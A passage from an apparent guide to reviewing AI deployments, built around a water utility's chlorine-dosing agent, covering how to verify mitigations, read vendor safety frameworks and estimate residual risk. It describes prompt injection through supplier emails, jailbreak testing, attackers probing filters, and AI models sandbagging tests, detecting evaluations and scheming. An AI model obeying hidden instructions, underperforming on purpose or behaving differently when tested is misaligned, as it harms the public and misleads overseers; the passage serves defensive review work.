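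The absence of a type of incident from the records is poor evidence that it will not happen. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that attracted publicity compared with those that were most likely or most severe. The records also lag behind the technology. In the RiskLens collection, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products listed up to October 2024 and 18% of those added over the following twenty months. If a reviewer finds no past incident involving an agent that controls a city's pumps, that is mainly evidence that few such agents have existed.

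Reviewers should write their own pathways first, because seeing a list from a database or a language model early on may narrow what they think of. They can then search for incidents that share a failure mechanism, and after that ask a language model what is missing. They should put each addition through the same five links and record where it came from, so that a later reviewer can tell which sources contributed pathways the team had not already thought of.

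## Checking which mitigations are in place

The pathway test doesn't account for filters, prompts or approval rules, so a pathway can remain after the test even when the deployer has several measures against it. The reviewer examines those measures next. Deployers usually list them in a policy or sales document, and the reviewer has to turn that list into a table of facts about what would stop each pathway.

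### Attaching each mitigation to a link

Published lists of mitigations often leave out what each one is for. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an exploratory analysis of what the world's 100 largest companies publish, found that 71 reported at least one AI mitigation but rarely linked mitigations to specific risks. Without that link, an outsider cannot judge whether a mitigation is adequate. The voluntary Hiroshima AI Process framework, which companies use to report how they manage AI risk, has the same gap. Its second version, released in May 2026, has no questions about which risks an organization faces or which mitigation addresses which risk.

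The reviewer can avoid this problem by starting from the pathways. For each link in every surviving pathway, the reviewer asks what would break it, then records the mitigation, the conditions in which it works and its owner. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is checking. That person should be able to repair the mitigation and should be someone who would notice if it stopped working.

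Some links will have no mitigation, and the reviewer includes those gaps in the findings. The deployer will also have some mitigations that don't match any link. For example, a course on AI ethics may be worthwhile, but the reviewer doesn't credit it here if no pathway depends on what it teaches.

A mitigation's name can also be too vague to show what was done. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey of published advice, places 125 of 831 mitigations under "risk management", ranging from a formal engineering analysis of hazards to background checks on purchases. The Initiative warns that an organization could do almost anything that identifies or reduces AI risk and claim to be doing risk management. "Red teaming" is just as vague. If the water utility's list includes "we red-team the agent", the reviewer should ask for something like "in March, two testers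 spent four days trying to make the agent overdose the water through supplier emails". If nobody can supply those details, the reviewer should treat the entry as an unsupported claim.

### The four verification levels

Each mitigation gets a verification level based on the best evidence the reviewer has seen for it.

| Level | What it means | Evidence that earns it | How that evidence misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
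| Claimed | Someone asserts that the mitigation exists. | An interview, a sales page or a questionnaire | The speaker may be describing a plan, another product or last year's system. |
| Documented | An approved text specifies the mitigation. | A dated policy, procedure or design document | Staff may ignore the text, or the system may have changed since someone wrote it. |
| Operating | The mitigation is running in the live deployment. | The live configuration, plus several weeks of logs | Logs can prove that a control ran without proving that it would catch a dangerous case. |
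| Tested | The mitigation stopped the kind of event it exists to stop. | A witnessed drill or an adversarial test, in which testers try to defeat it | Staff may expect the drill, and testers may be less skilled or less patient than a real attacker. |

A dose cap at the water utility could move through all four levels. It is claimed when a contractor mentions it in a meeting, documented when the reviewer finds it in the controller's specification, and operating when an engineer opens the live controller's settings and the reviewer sees that the cap is on. To test it, the engineer isolates the dosing pump and sends a command for ten times the normal dose from the agent's account. The cap passes if the controller rejects the command. This test might take ten minutes, and it can expose faults that don't show on the settings screen, such as a cap in the wrong units or one that applies only to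 human operators.

If a mitigation fails its test, the reviewer records the failure and gives the mitigation no credit, even if it is well documented. Every level also needs a date and a version number. When the vendor replaces the model or someone widens the agent's permissions, any mitigation that depended on the old model or permissions drops back to "documented" until someone checks it again.

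Logs of human approval are the easiest to misread. Suppose the utility's log shows that operators approved all 1,200 of the agent's requests for large dose changes in three months, usually within two seconds. The approval step is operating, but the log would look the same if every request had been safe or if nobody had read any of them. Francesca Rossi, who leads AI governance at IBM, warns in IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026) that oversight "becomes symbolic" when people are overloaded or lack the right information. The reviewer can test whether operators catch unsafe requests by mixing 20 of them into an ordinary simulator session and counting how many are rejected.

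A mitigation can pass every trial in such a test and still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Twenty passes out of 20 are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the reviewer needs about 300 passes without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%. Running that many trials is easy for an automatic filter but impractical for a night-shift drill, so a tested human control usually deserves less confidence than a tested automatic one.

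The calculation also assumes that real events resemble the trials. That assumption is weaker for an intrusion than for a stuck sensor, because an intruder looks for cases the testers forgot.

The four levels are a synthesis, and it is unclear whether two reviewers would assign them the same way. They measure the quality of the evidence, not the strength of the mitigation. For example, a reviewer may have excellent evidence that an email filter stops only 60% of attacks.

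### The mitigation table

The table below covers the pathway in which someone hides an instruction in an email or a maintenance log and the agent overdoses the water.

| Mitigation | Link it should break | Owner | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that teaches the model to ignore hidden instructions | Capability: the agent obeys text in its data | The vendor's safety lead | The vendor's test report covers an earlier version. | Documented |
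| Approval for dose changes above 10% | Affordance: the agent can order any dose | The operations manager | The rule is in the live prompt, but the agent broke it in 3 of 40 trials. | None (failed its test) |
| Dose cap in the controller | Affordance: the agent can order any dose | Nobody | The contractor promises it in the next update. | Claimed |
| High-chlorine alarm | Route to scale: the water reaches thousands of homes | The duty operator | The log shows the alarm sounding most days. | Operating |
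| Emergency cut-off, day shift | Route to scale: the water reaches thousands of homes | The shift supervisor | In an unannounced drill, the supervisor cut the agent's access in six minutes. | Tested |
| Emergency cut-off, night shift | Route to scale: the water reaches thousands of homes | Nobody | No one on site has the authority. | None (doesn't exist) |

The utility's safety document could truthfully list five mitigations, since it would probably combine the two cut-off rows into "a supervisor can stop the agent at any time the supervisor is on duty". Only one of the five has passed a test, and it works only by day. Splitting a mitigation by shift, site or user group is tedious, but it often reveals gaps that a general statement hides.

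The reviewer should also time how long an operator takes to respond to the alarm. An alarm that sounds most days is clearly running, but operators may have learned to ignore it. The table shows that the easiest improvement is a dose cap. It would work on both shifts and against both versions of the chlorine accident, but nobody is responsible for it.

### Checking for omissions

The table lists only the mitigations that someone thought to look for. The best available aid for finding the rest is the taxonomy that Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) published in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the fuller version of the Initiative's survey. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, standards and academic reports, then grouped similar entries and revised the groups three times. The final version has four groups and 23 subcategories, which cover all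 but 16 of the entries.

| Group | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Board structure and oversight; risk management; conflict-of-interest protections; whistleblower reporting and protection; safety decision frameworks; environmental impact management; societal impact assessment |
| Technical and security | Model and infrastructure security; model alignment; model safety engineering; content safety controls |
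| Operational process | Testing and auditing; data governance; access management; staged deployment; post-deployment monitoring; incident response and recovery |
| Transparency and accountability | System documentation; risk disclosure; incident reporting; governance disclosure; third-party system access; user rights and recourse |

After filling in the mitigation table, the reviewer goes through the 23 subcategories and asks whether any mitigation under each would break a link that is still open. At the utility, the reviewer might ask under "staged deployment" why the agent controls the whole plant when it could have started with one treatment line. Under "incident response and recovery", the reviewer might find that nobody has a plan for flushing the pipes and warning residents. A dosing agent doesn't need a mitigation in every subcategory, so a blank is not necessarily a fault.

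The MIT AI Risk Initiative stresses that the number of entries in a subcategory doesn't show how important a measure is or how widely organizations have adopted it. Testing and auditing has the most entries, with 127. Model alignment, meaning methods that make a system follow human intentions, hardly appears, although the Initiative considers it fundamental to preventing catastrophe. The counts also reflect document length, since two long documents of the 13, one from NIST and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries, or 45%.

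The database of mitigations is still being updated, so a reviewer should check for additions on its home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* The 13 documents mostly address organizations that develop and deploy the most advanced AI systems, and the Initiative acknowledges that it does not understand what others, such as corporate buyers, could do. None of the 23 subcategories specifically covers overseeing agents. For a system like the dosing agent, the reviewer should therefore rely more on the pathways than on this check.

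An entry in the database shows that someone recommended a measure, but it isn't evidence that the measure works or that anyone uses it. Four of the 13 documents don't link their mitigations to any risk, so the reviewer will often have to work out the link.

A deployer can use a language model to extract the mitigations from its policies, but for every row the model proposes, a person should open the source and find the passage. The Initiative found that the models of early 2025 missed some mitigations, merged others and occasionally invented one. Newer models may do better, but checking their output still takes little effort.

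### Mitigations inherited from the developer

A deployer that buys access to a model depends partly on protections that it didn't build and cannot see. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, maps five practices that developers use:

- filtering the data before they train the model;
- post-training techniques, which change how the trained model behaves;
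- monitoring how people use it;
- controlling who gets access;
- evaluating the model before release, which informs the other safeguards and the release conditions.

The vendor's mitigations belong in the mitigation table, in separate rows from the deployer's own. Mixing the two makes it hard to tell what would happen if the vendor changed something. For example, a utility that has no filter of its own and relies on the model's training to resist hidden instructions could lose its only protection when the vendor updates the model.

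The deployer cannot inspect the training data, but it can check much of what the vendor promises:

1. Ask which mitigations apply to this version and this way of reaching the model. A filter on the vendor's public chat site may not run on the interface that business customers use.
2. Compare the vendor's test report with the deployment record. A model that resisted hidden instructions in a chat window may not resist them when it has tools and reads hundreds of emails a day.
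3. Make a copy of the deployment with no connection to live equipment, switch off the deployer's own filters and rules, and try the pathway's trigger. Whatever still stops it is the inherited protection.
4. Arrange with the vendor to send a harmless request that should set off its monitoring, and time how long it takes for someone to get in touch.
5. Keep a fixed set of these tests and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model.

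The deployer should get written permission first, since a vendor could mistake the tests for an attack and suspend the account. Some tests are also unsuitable for a deployer to run. For example, a water utility shouldn't try to extract instructions for a nerve agent to see whether the model refuses. For that kind of risk, the deployer has to use an evaluation by the vendor or a specialist institute, and the mitigation will usually stay at "documented".

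A deployment can inherit protections from more than one company. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the Australian Public Service increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models. A government department there inherits some protections from Microsoft itself and some from OpenAI through Microsoft. The reviewer needs to know which of OpenAI's safeguards still operate inside Copilot and which Microsoft has replaced, and only Microsoft can easily answer that.

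### What a developer's safety framework proves

A vendor may answer such questions by sending its published safety framework, which is its policy for managing severe risks. The framework is useful, but it can support a rating no higher than "documented" for any mitigation, and two studies suggest that much of the wording in such frameworks doesn't support even that rating.

Coggins and colleagues analyzed version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. They applied affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for different people, to the written policy. For each relevant passage, they asked how strongly it binds the chief executive (or a delegate), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They distinguished a "demand", which nobody can work around, from weaker forms such as a "request". They also compared the framework's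 priorities with the 24 MIT risk subdomains.

Coggins and colleagues found no demands for evaluation in OpenAI's framework. They found requests for evaluation in only three risk subdomains, each only partly covered, and requests for research in three more. For the other 18, the wording only allows evaluation. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. The researchers conclude that the framework guarantees no mitigation.

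That conclusion is partly built into the method. They describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but no PDF can force anyone to act, so no company's policy could pass. Their claim that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities also seems overstated, because it rests on OpenAI dropping the labels "low" and "medium" after they had played no operational role. That looks more like permission than encouragement. Their evidence that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee is the 2024 announcement of its creation, which can't show who sat on it a year later.

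Analyzing who can overrule whom helps a reviewer tell which mitigations are in place. If a vendor's safety group can only advise, the fact that it recommended a safeguard is not evidence that the company adopted it. The reviewer should ask what the company decided after the recommendation.

Since that analysis, OpenAI has published a May 2026 document for California and the EU that covers harmful manipulation, which version 2 had left out. The law also now gives such documents more force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These fines have little effect if a company's framework says only that it "may" do something.

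Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how common such wording is. They graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780 for consistency.

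Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, which suggests that many gaps come from choice rather than technical limits.

The scores for mitigations vary by type:

- Security against the theft of models is the most specific area. Amazon scored 74%, partly for naming its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored 0%.
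- Safeguards against misuse never scored above 40%.
- Measures against loss of control had a median of 6%, and companies mostly described research plans.

No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). This may be the most serious gap for a deployer, because if the vendor doesn't state an acceptable failure rate, a tester who gets past a safeguard in 4 of 100 attempts can't tell whether it is performing as intended.

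Developers can also weaken a framework's wording without announcing it. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework said that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through further testing. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. A reviewer who relies on a framework should keep a dated copy and compare it with the current version at each review.

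These grades assess documents, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Another company may do careful work that it never publishes. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, also led the paper that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose both connections and publish their reasons for every score. Reviewers can use the grades to find where a vendor's text is vague, but they are a poor basis for choosing the safest vendor.

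### The case for flexible wording

Developers have reasons to word their frameworks loosely. A framework covers capabilities that don't exist yet, and a company that commits to a particular safeguard now may later find that it doesn't work. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Detailed promises can also create legal liability, which gives a company a reason to describe fewer safeguards than it uses.

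OpenAI presents its framework as one part of a larger "safety stack". When it released o3 and o4-mini, it also tested them for problems outside the framework's priorities, including bias, hallucinations and deception, so a reader of the framework alone would underestimate that work. Under the framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", which prevents advisers from blocking a decision by failing to make a recommendation.

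A developer can also change its commitments openly. Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Critics can dispute those reasons without having to find the change themselves by comparing the two versions.

Uncertainty is a convincing reason for flexible wording about future models but a weak one for the model on sale, because the vendor knows which filters it runs today and could describe them exactly. Stelling and colleagues also accept that outside audits can hold a company to account without firm public promises, because auditors check what the company does. A reviewer can therefore accept flexible wording from a vendor that provides logs, test results or an auditor's report. If the vendor provides only its framework, a safeguard it says it "may" use should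 stay at "claimed", because the framework documents only an option to use it.

### Grading a system from the inside

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment that outsiders can carry out within an organization, with the aim of going beyond published text. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and the communities the system affects. They then interview these people about every stage of the system's life, collect data, code and documents, and grade each topic as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".

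Each topic gets one grade for process and another for outcome. One topic, for example, is whether the system fits the organization's existing work. A team that studied current procedures and won support for changing them would score well on process, but badly on outcome if the old procedures still worked better. Separate grades are useful for mitigations too, because a deployer can follow an excellent procedure for choosing an alarm and still install one that nobody hears.

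The assessor then gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor didn't have enough access to judge. The others mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or follows best practice. Giving inadequate access its own rating keeps a refusal to share evidence from passing as a clean result.

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, then asked six experts what they thought of the method.

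In interviews, staff at the company said that leaders had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. An end-user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people who needed help, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one participant struggled to recall decisions from its early stages. A reviewer who waits until launch to ask why a mitigation exists may find that nobody remembers the reason.

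The experts generally thought the method was comprehensive and easy to learn, but had doubts about its use. One found it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several wanted changes for companies that build on another company's model, as most deployers do. Another could not imagine any organization they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which could benefit from a market for such services, sponsored the center that funded the research.

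Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and it is weakest on outcomes. In the two trials, they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They learned about the systems only from interviews, so every mitigation would be rated "claimed" on the four-level scale.

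## Estimating the risk that remains

Once the mitigation table is complete, the reviewer estimates how severe the harm at the end of each pathway could be and how likely it still is, counting only verified mitigations.

### One pathway in numbers

The reviewer first estimates severity as a range. At the water utility, the most likely result of a tenfold overdose is 200 serious injuries. There might be only 20 if the duty operator warns residents at once, or 5,000 if the water reaches homes at the morning peak and nobody issues a warning. A common formula for averaging such a range counts the most likely value four times, which gives (20 + 4 × 200 + 5,000) ÷ 6 = 970. That is almost five times the most likely figure, so a reviewer who recorded only 200 would understate the harm.

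*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates overall risk by multiplying how often something triggers the chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the harm. If an outsider plants a dangerous instruction in the utility's emails once in 50 years, and the agent obeys one such instruction in 20, an overdose would happen about once in 1,000 years with no mitigations, which matches the engineers' original figure.

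Only the alarm and the emergency cut-off lower the estimate, because the dose cap is still only a contractor's promise and the approval rule failed its test. If drills show that the day shift stops four overdoses out of five, and the day shift covers two-thirds of the hours, the chance that nobody stops an overdose is (2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1), or 47%, assuming none are stopped during the remaining hours. The residual risk is then about 1 in 2,100 a year.

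This estimate assumes the intruder picks an hour at random. An intruder who knows the shift pattern would strike at night, which puts the risk back at 1 in 1,000. A tested cap that failed 2% of the time would cut that risk to 1 in 50,000 at any hour.

The first number is the least reliable, because nobody has data on how often people plant instructions in a water company's emails. If the true rate is once in five years, every result above is ten times too low. The reviewer should mark such guesses so that a decision-maker can see which part of the estimate would change the answer if it were wrong.

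This calculation is a very small probabilistic risk assessment. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 methods for analyzing and evaluating AI risk, and five are especially useful here.

| Method | What it produces | Use in a deployment review |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A rating from a grid of likelihood and severity | Showing many pathways on one page |
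| Probabilistic risk assessment | A probability for a chain of events, with its uncertainty | Pathways whose steps someone can count or test |
| Delphi method | Expert judgements, revised over several rounds | Links for which no data exist |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe | Showing why anyone should believe the estimate |
| Risk tiers | Levels that trigger set actions | Connecting the estimate to a decision |

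### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, where each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues against them but acknowledges that they are simple, that their traffic-light colors are easy to read, and that people can fill them in with almost no data. Some AI developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks.

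*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) identifies four mathematical faults in risk matrices. They can arise, for example, in a matrix that rates a yearly chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as "unlikely" and anything higher as "likely", and rates 10 to 100 casualties as "serious" and more than 100 as "catastrophic".

- **Poor resolution.** A 1 in 800 chance of 120 casualties and a 1 in 125 chance of 40,000 casualties share a cell, although the second has over 2,000 times the expected harm. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.
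- **Errors.** A 1 in 80 chance of 12 casualties gets a higher rating than a 1 in 125 chance of 90, although the second has nearly five times the expected harm.
- **Poor use of resources.** A mitigation that cuts the chance from 1 in 110 to 1 in 900 doesn't change the rating, whereas one that cuts it from 1 in 95 to 1 in 105 does. A manager who wants a better color would buy the second.
- **Ambiguous inputs.** One person rates the chlorine overdose "serious" because 20 injuries are possible, and another rates it "catastrophic" because 200 are likely.

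Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. A risk with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low", and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. One with frequency 0.1 and severity 0.65 is rated "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.065. In this example every "medium" risk has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, so the ratings put them in the wrong order every time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out in its discussion of Cox that mixtures of frequent small risks and rare large ones are quite common. Reviews of catastrophic risk usually deal with such mixtures.

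Cox's test assumes that risks should be ranked by frequency times severity, and a reviewer who puts severity first may not accept every ranking this produces. Even so, a matrix has poor resolution, which is worst at the top of the scale because the last band usually has no upper limit. An event that injures 150 people and one that kills a million then get the same label. A matrix is acceptable as a display if its bands are defined numerically and each entry also shows the underlying estimate, but the reviewer shouldn't use its colors to rank pathways or choose mitigations.

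### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power estimate the probability of an accident by breaking it into steps. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, adapted this approach to AI and tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
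3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as the hardest task it solves on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had a model of that ability.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of possible yearly damage.

At the fifth step, experts give their estimates separately, discuss them, and then revise them. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. At the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and recalculates the result. The output might be a 10% chance of more than a billion dollars of damage in a year.

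When every stage of a route must succeed, the stages' probabilities are multiplied. If an attacker has several independent routes and needs only one, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…, where *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the chances that each route works. Four separate routes to an overdose, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, give a total of about 1 in 250. A deployment's total risk may therefore be intolerable even if the risk from each route looks tolerable.

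Building one risk model with the full procedure can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covered nine scenarios and used nine cybersecurity experts to estimate what AI adds. Murray and colleagues also tried language models as substitute experts. The models' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups, but that doesn't show the group was right.

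A deployer can use the parts that take little effort. Three people could independently estimate a range for each link in the chlorine pathway, then compare their reasons. They would have some data for a valve or a filter, but much less for an attack that has never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same contrast between cybersecurity experts, who can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, and experts on biological weapons, who have to reason mostly about attacks that have not occurred.

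Murray and colleagues acknowledge their method's limits. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Their choice of scenarios favors familiar kinds of attack. They give no figure for total risk because each scenario needed so much detail that they had to give up breadth. They make no claim about diffuse harms that build up over time, so the sixth heading of the default list needs other evidence.

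### Layers that fail together

Most deployers rely on several imperfect mitigations rather than one very good one, an approach known as defense in depth. If each of three mitigations fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose that three layers each fail 10% of the time, and that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three, so this cause occurs 1% of the time. The other failures are independent and affect each layer about 9% of the time, so all three coincide about 0.07% of the time (0.09³). In total, the three layers fail together about 1.1% of the time. This is eleven times the 0.1% rate expected if all failures were independent, even though each layer still fails 10% of the time when tested alone.

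A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%. Money is therefore better spent here on separating the existing layers than on adding another.

AI deployments have many possible shared causes:

- **The same model.** The utility might use a second copy of the agent's model to check its commands. An instruction that fools the first copy may fool the second.
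- **The same supplier.** One faulty update could change the agent and the filter that screens its emails on the same night.
- **The same tired reviewer.** If the night operator approves large doses and also answers the alarm, an operator who has stopped paying attention removes both protections.
- **The same data.** A stuck sensor can mislead the agent and keep the alarm silent.
- **The same credentials.** An intruder with an administrator's password could raise the dose cap and delete the log.

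The reviewer can take the layers two at a time and ask what single event would defeat both. Joint tests are better still, because separate reports on each layer can't show how often all the layers miss the same case. A tester can send the same 200 hidden instructions through the filter, the model and the checker together and count the ones that all three miss.

Murray and colleagues assume in their risk models that capability tests are accurate. If an AI model deliberately underperforms in tests, known as sandbagging, or if testers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other number in the risk models.

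### What a clean test proves

As the verification step showed, 300 random trials without a failure limit a mitigation's plausible failure rate to about 1%, at 95% confidence. That bound is useful for a control that faces one dangerous command a year, but a filter that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day could still fail up to 100 times daily. Testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, so very low failure rates usually have to come from physical limits and independent layers.

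The bound does not hold when an attacker chooses the cases. Suppose that one attack in every 1,000 gets through a filter. A tester who tries 300 attacks has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who uses a script to try 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. For malicious pathways, the reviewer should ask how long a skilled attacker took to get through the filter, and treat the percentage of test attacks blocked as minor evidence.

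The bound also doesn't hold if the model behaves differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If the dosing agent detects that it is in a simulator, 300 clean trials show only how it behaves in simulators. More trials of the same kind won't help, but a more realistic test might. A cap in the controller works whether or not the agent detects the simulator.

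### Safety cases

A safety case justifies a probability estimate by breaking one main claim into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. The utility's main claim might be that, until 30 June, the chance of the dosing agent seriously injuring more than 50 people is below 1 in 50,000 a year. Supporting claims could be that the controller rejects doses above the cap, that the agent cannot change the cap, and that no one person can remove it. A defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. The contractor's remote access to the controller is one, because a contractor's engineer could switch off the cap from home.

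Every supporting claim has to be very reliable. If ten independent claims must all hold, and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they all do is only about 90%.

One of the most detailed public examples is Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company claims that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

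Six outsiders examined this case for about a day a week each over three months. Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise the argument's clarity but reject its conclusion as a basis for deployment. The case doesn't define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" means one research team or the whole of Google. The reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

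Their best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause was an ordinary mistake with privileged access, which required no exceptional stealth. This undermines DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. It is less decisive against the narrower claim about scheming, since a model that caused such an outage on purpose would still have to get its change past review. But the counterexample is very strong for a deployment review, which covers accidents as well as schemes.

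DeepMind itself listed several defeaters but did not say how large the remaining risk was or why it should be accepted. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not assess the remaining risk at all. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case to make a decision or only published it as research, so their findings may be harsher than a research paper deserves.

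Deployers should give each unresolved doubt an owner and an estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how developers in established safety-critical industries document what they did about each residual risk, and how a named risk owner then either accepts what remains or provides more resources. There is much less guidance for AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for building frontier AI safety cases are at an early stage, with little advice on how to use the results of risk analysis in a safety case.

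### Worldwide forecasts and a single deployment

A deployer with no data on a catastrophic pathway may be tempted to use the percentages from the Delphi study of 272 experts instead. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates under two scenarios covering the five years to late 2030. With no further AI-specific mitigations, the experts' estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, as noted earlier. Five risks remain above 10% if organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

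| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Power centralization | 11% |

All 24 risks stayed above 5%. Among the leading risks, competitive dynamics fell the most in relative terms, from 17% to 7%. That may mean the experts think competition is easier to manage than the other leading risks. But Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

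The percentages can't be added, since eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if all 18 were independent, and 10% if they were all the same event under different names. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability and expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, so the study doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

A reviewer also can't assign one deployment a share of the estimated risk. The estimates cover every AI system in the world, and dividing them by the number of systems would give a spell-checker the same share as an agent that controls a power grid. The forecasts don't estimate the risk of events that injure more than 50 people, which is what the water utility's reviewer is looking for. The study's catastrophe threshold for physical harm is more than a million deaths, and the utility serves only 400,000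 people.

The percentages are uncertain even for the world as a whole. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, depending on their specialty, and people who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. They consider their results broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is close enough to justify keeping a heading on the list, but not to tell a 12% risk from a 1.2% one.

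### What benchmark scores add

Benchmarks provide evidence about the model itself. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the EU Code's four risks. They ran each item on 18 models in its published form, in reworded versions, and inside a simulated deployment with a standing prompt, documents and a conversation history. The final score, where higher is safer, excludes the published form because a model may have seen it in training.

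The most useful result for a deployer is how much some scores changed between the published items and the simulated deployment. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87 to 93, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52.

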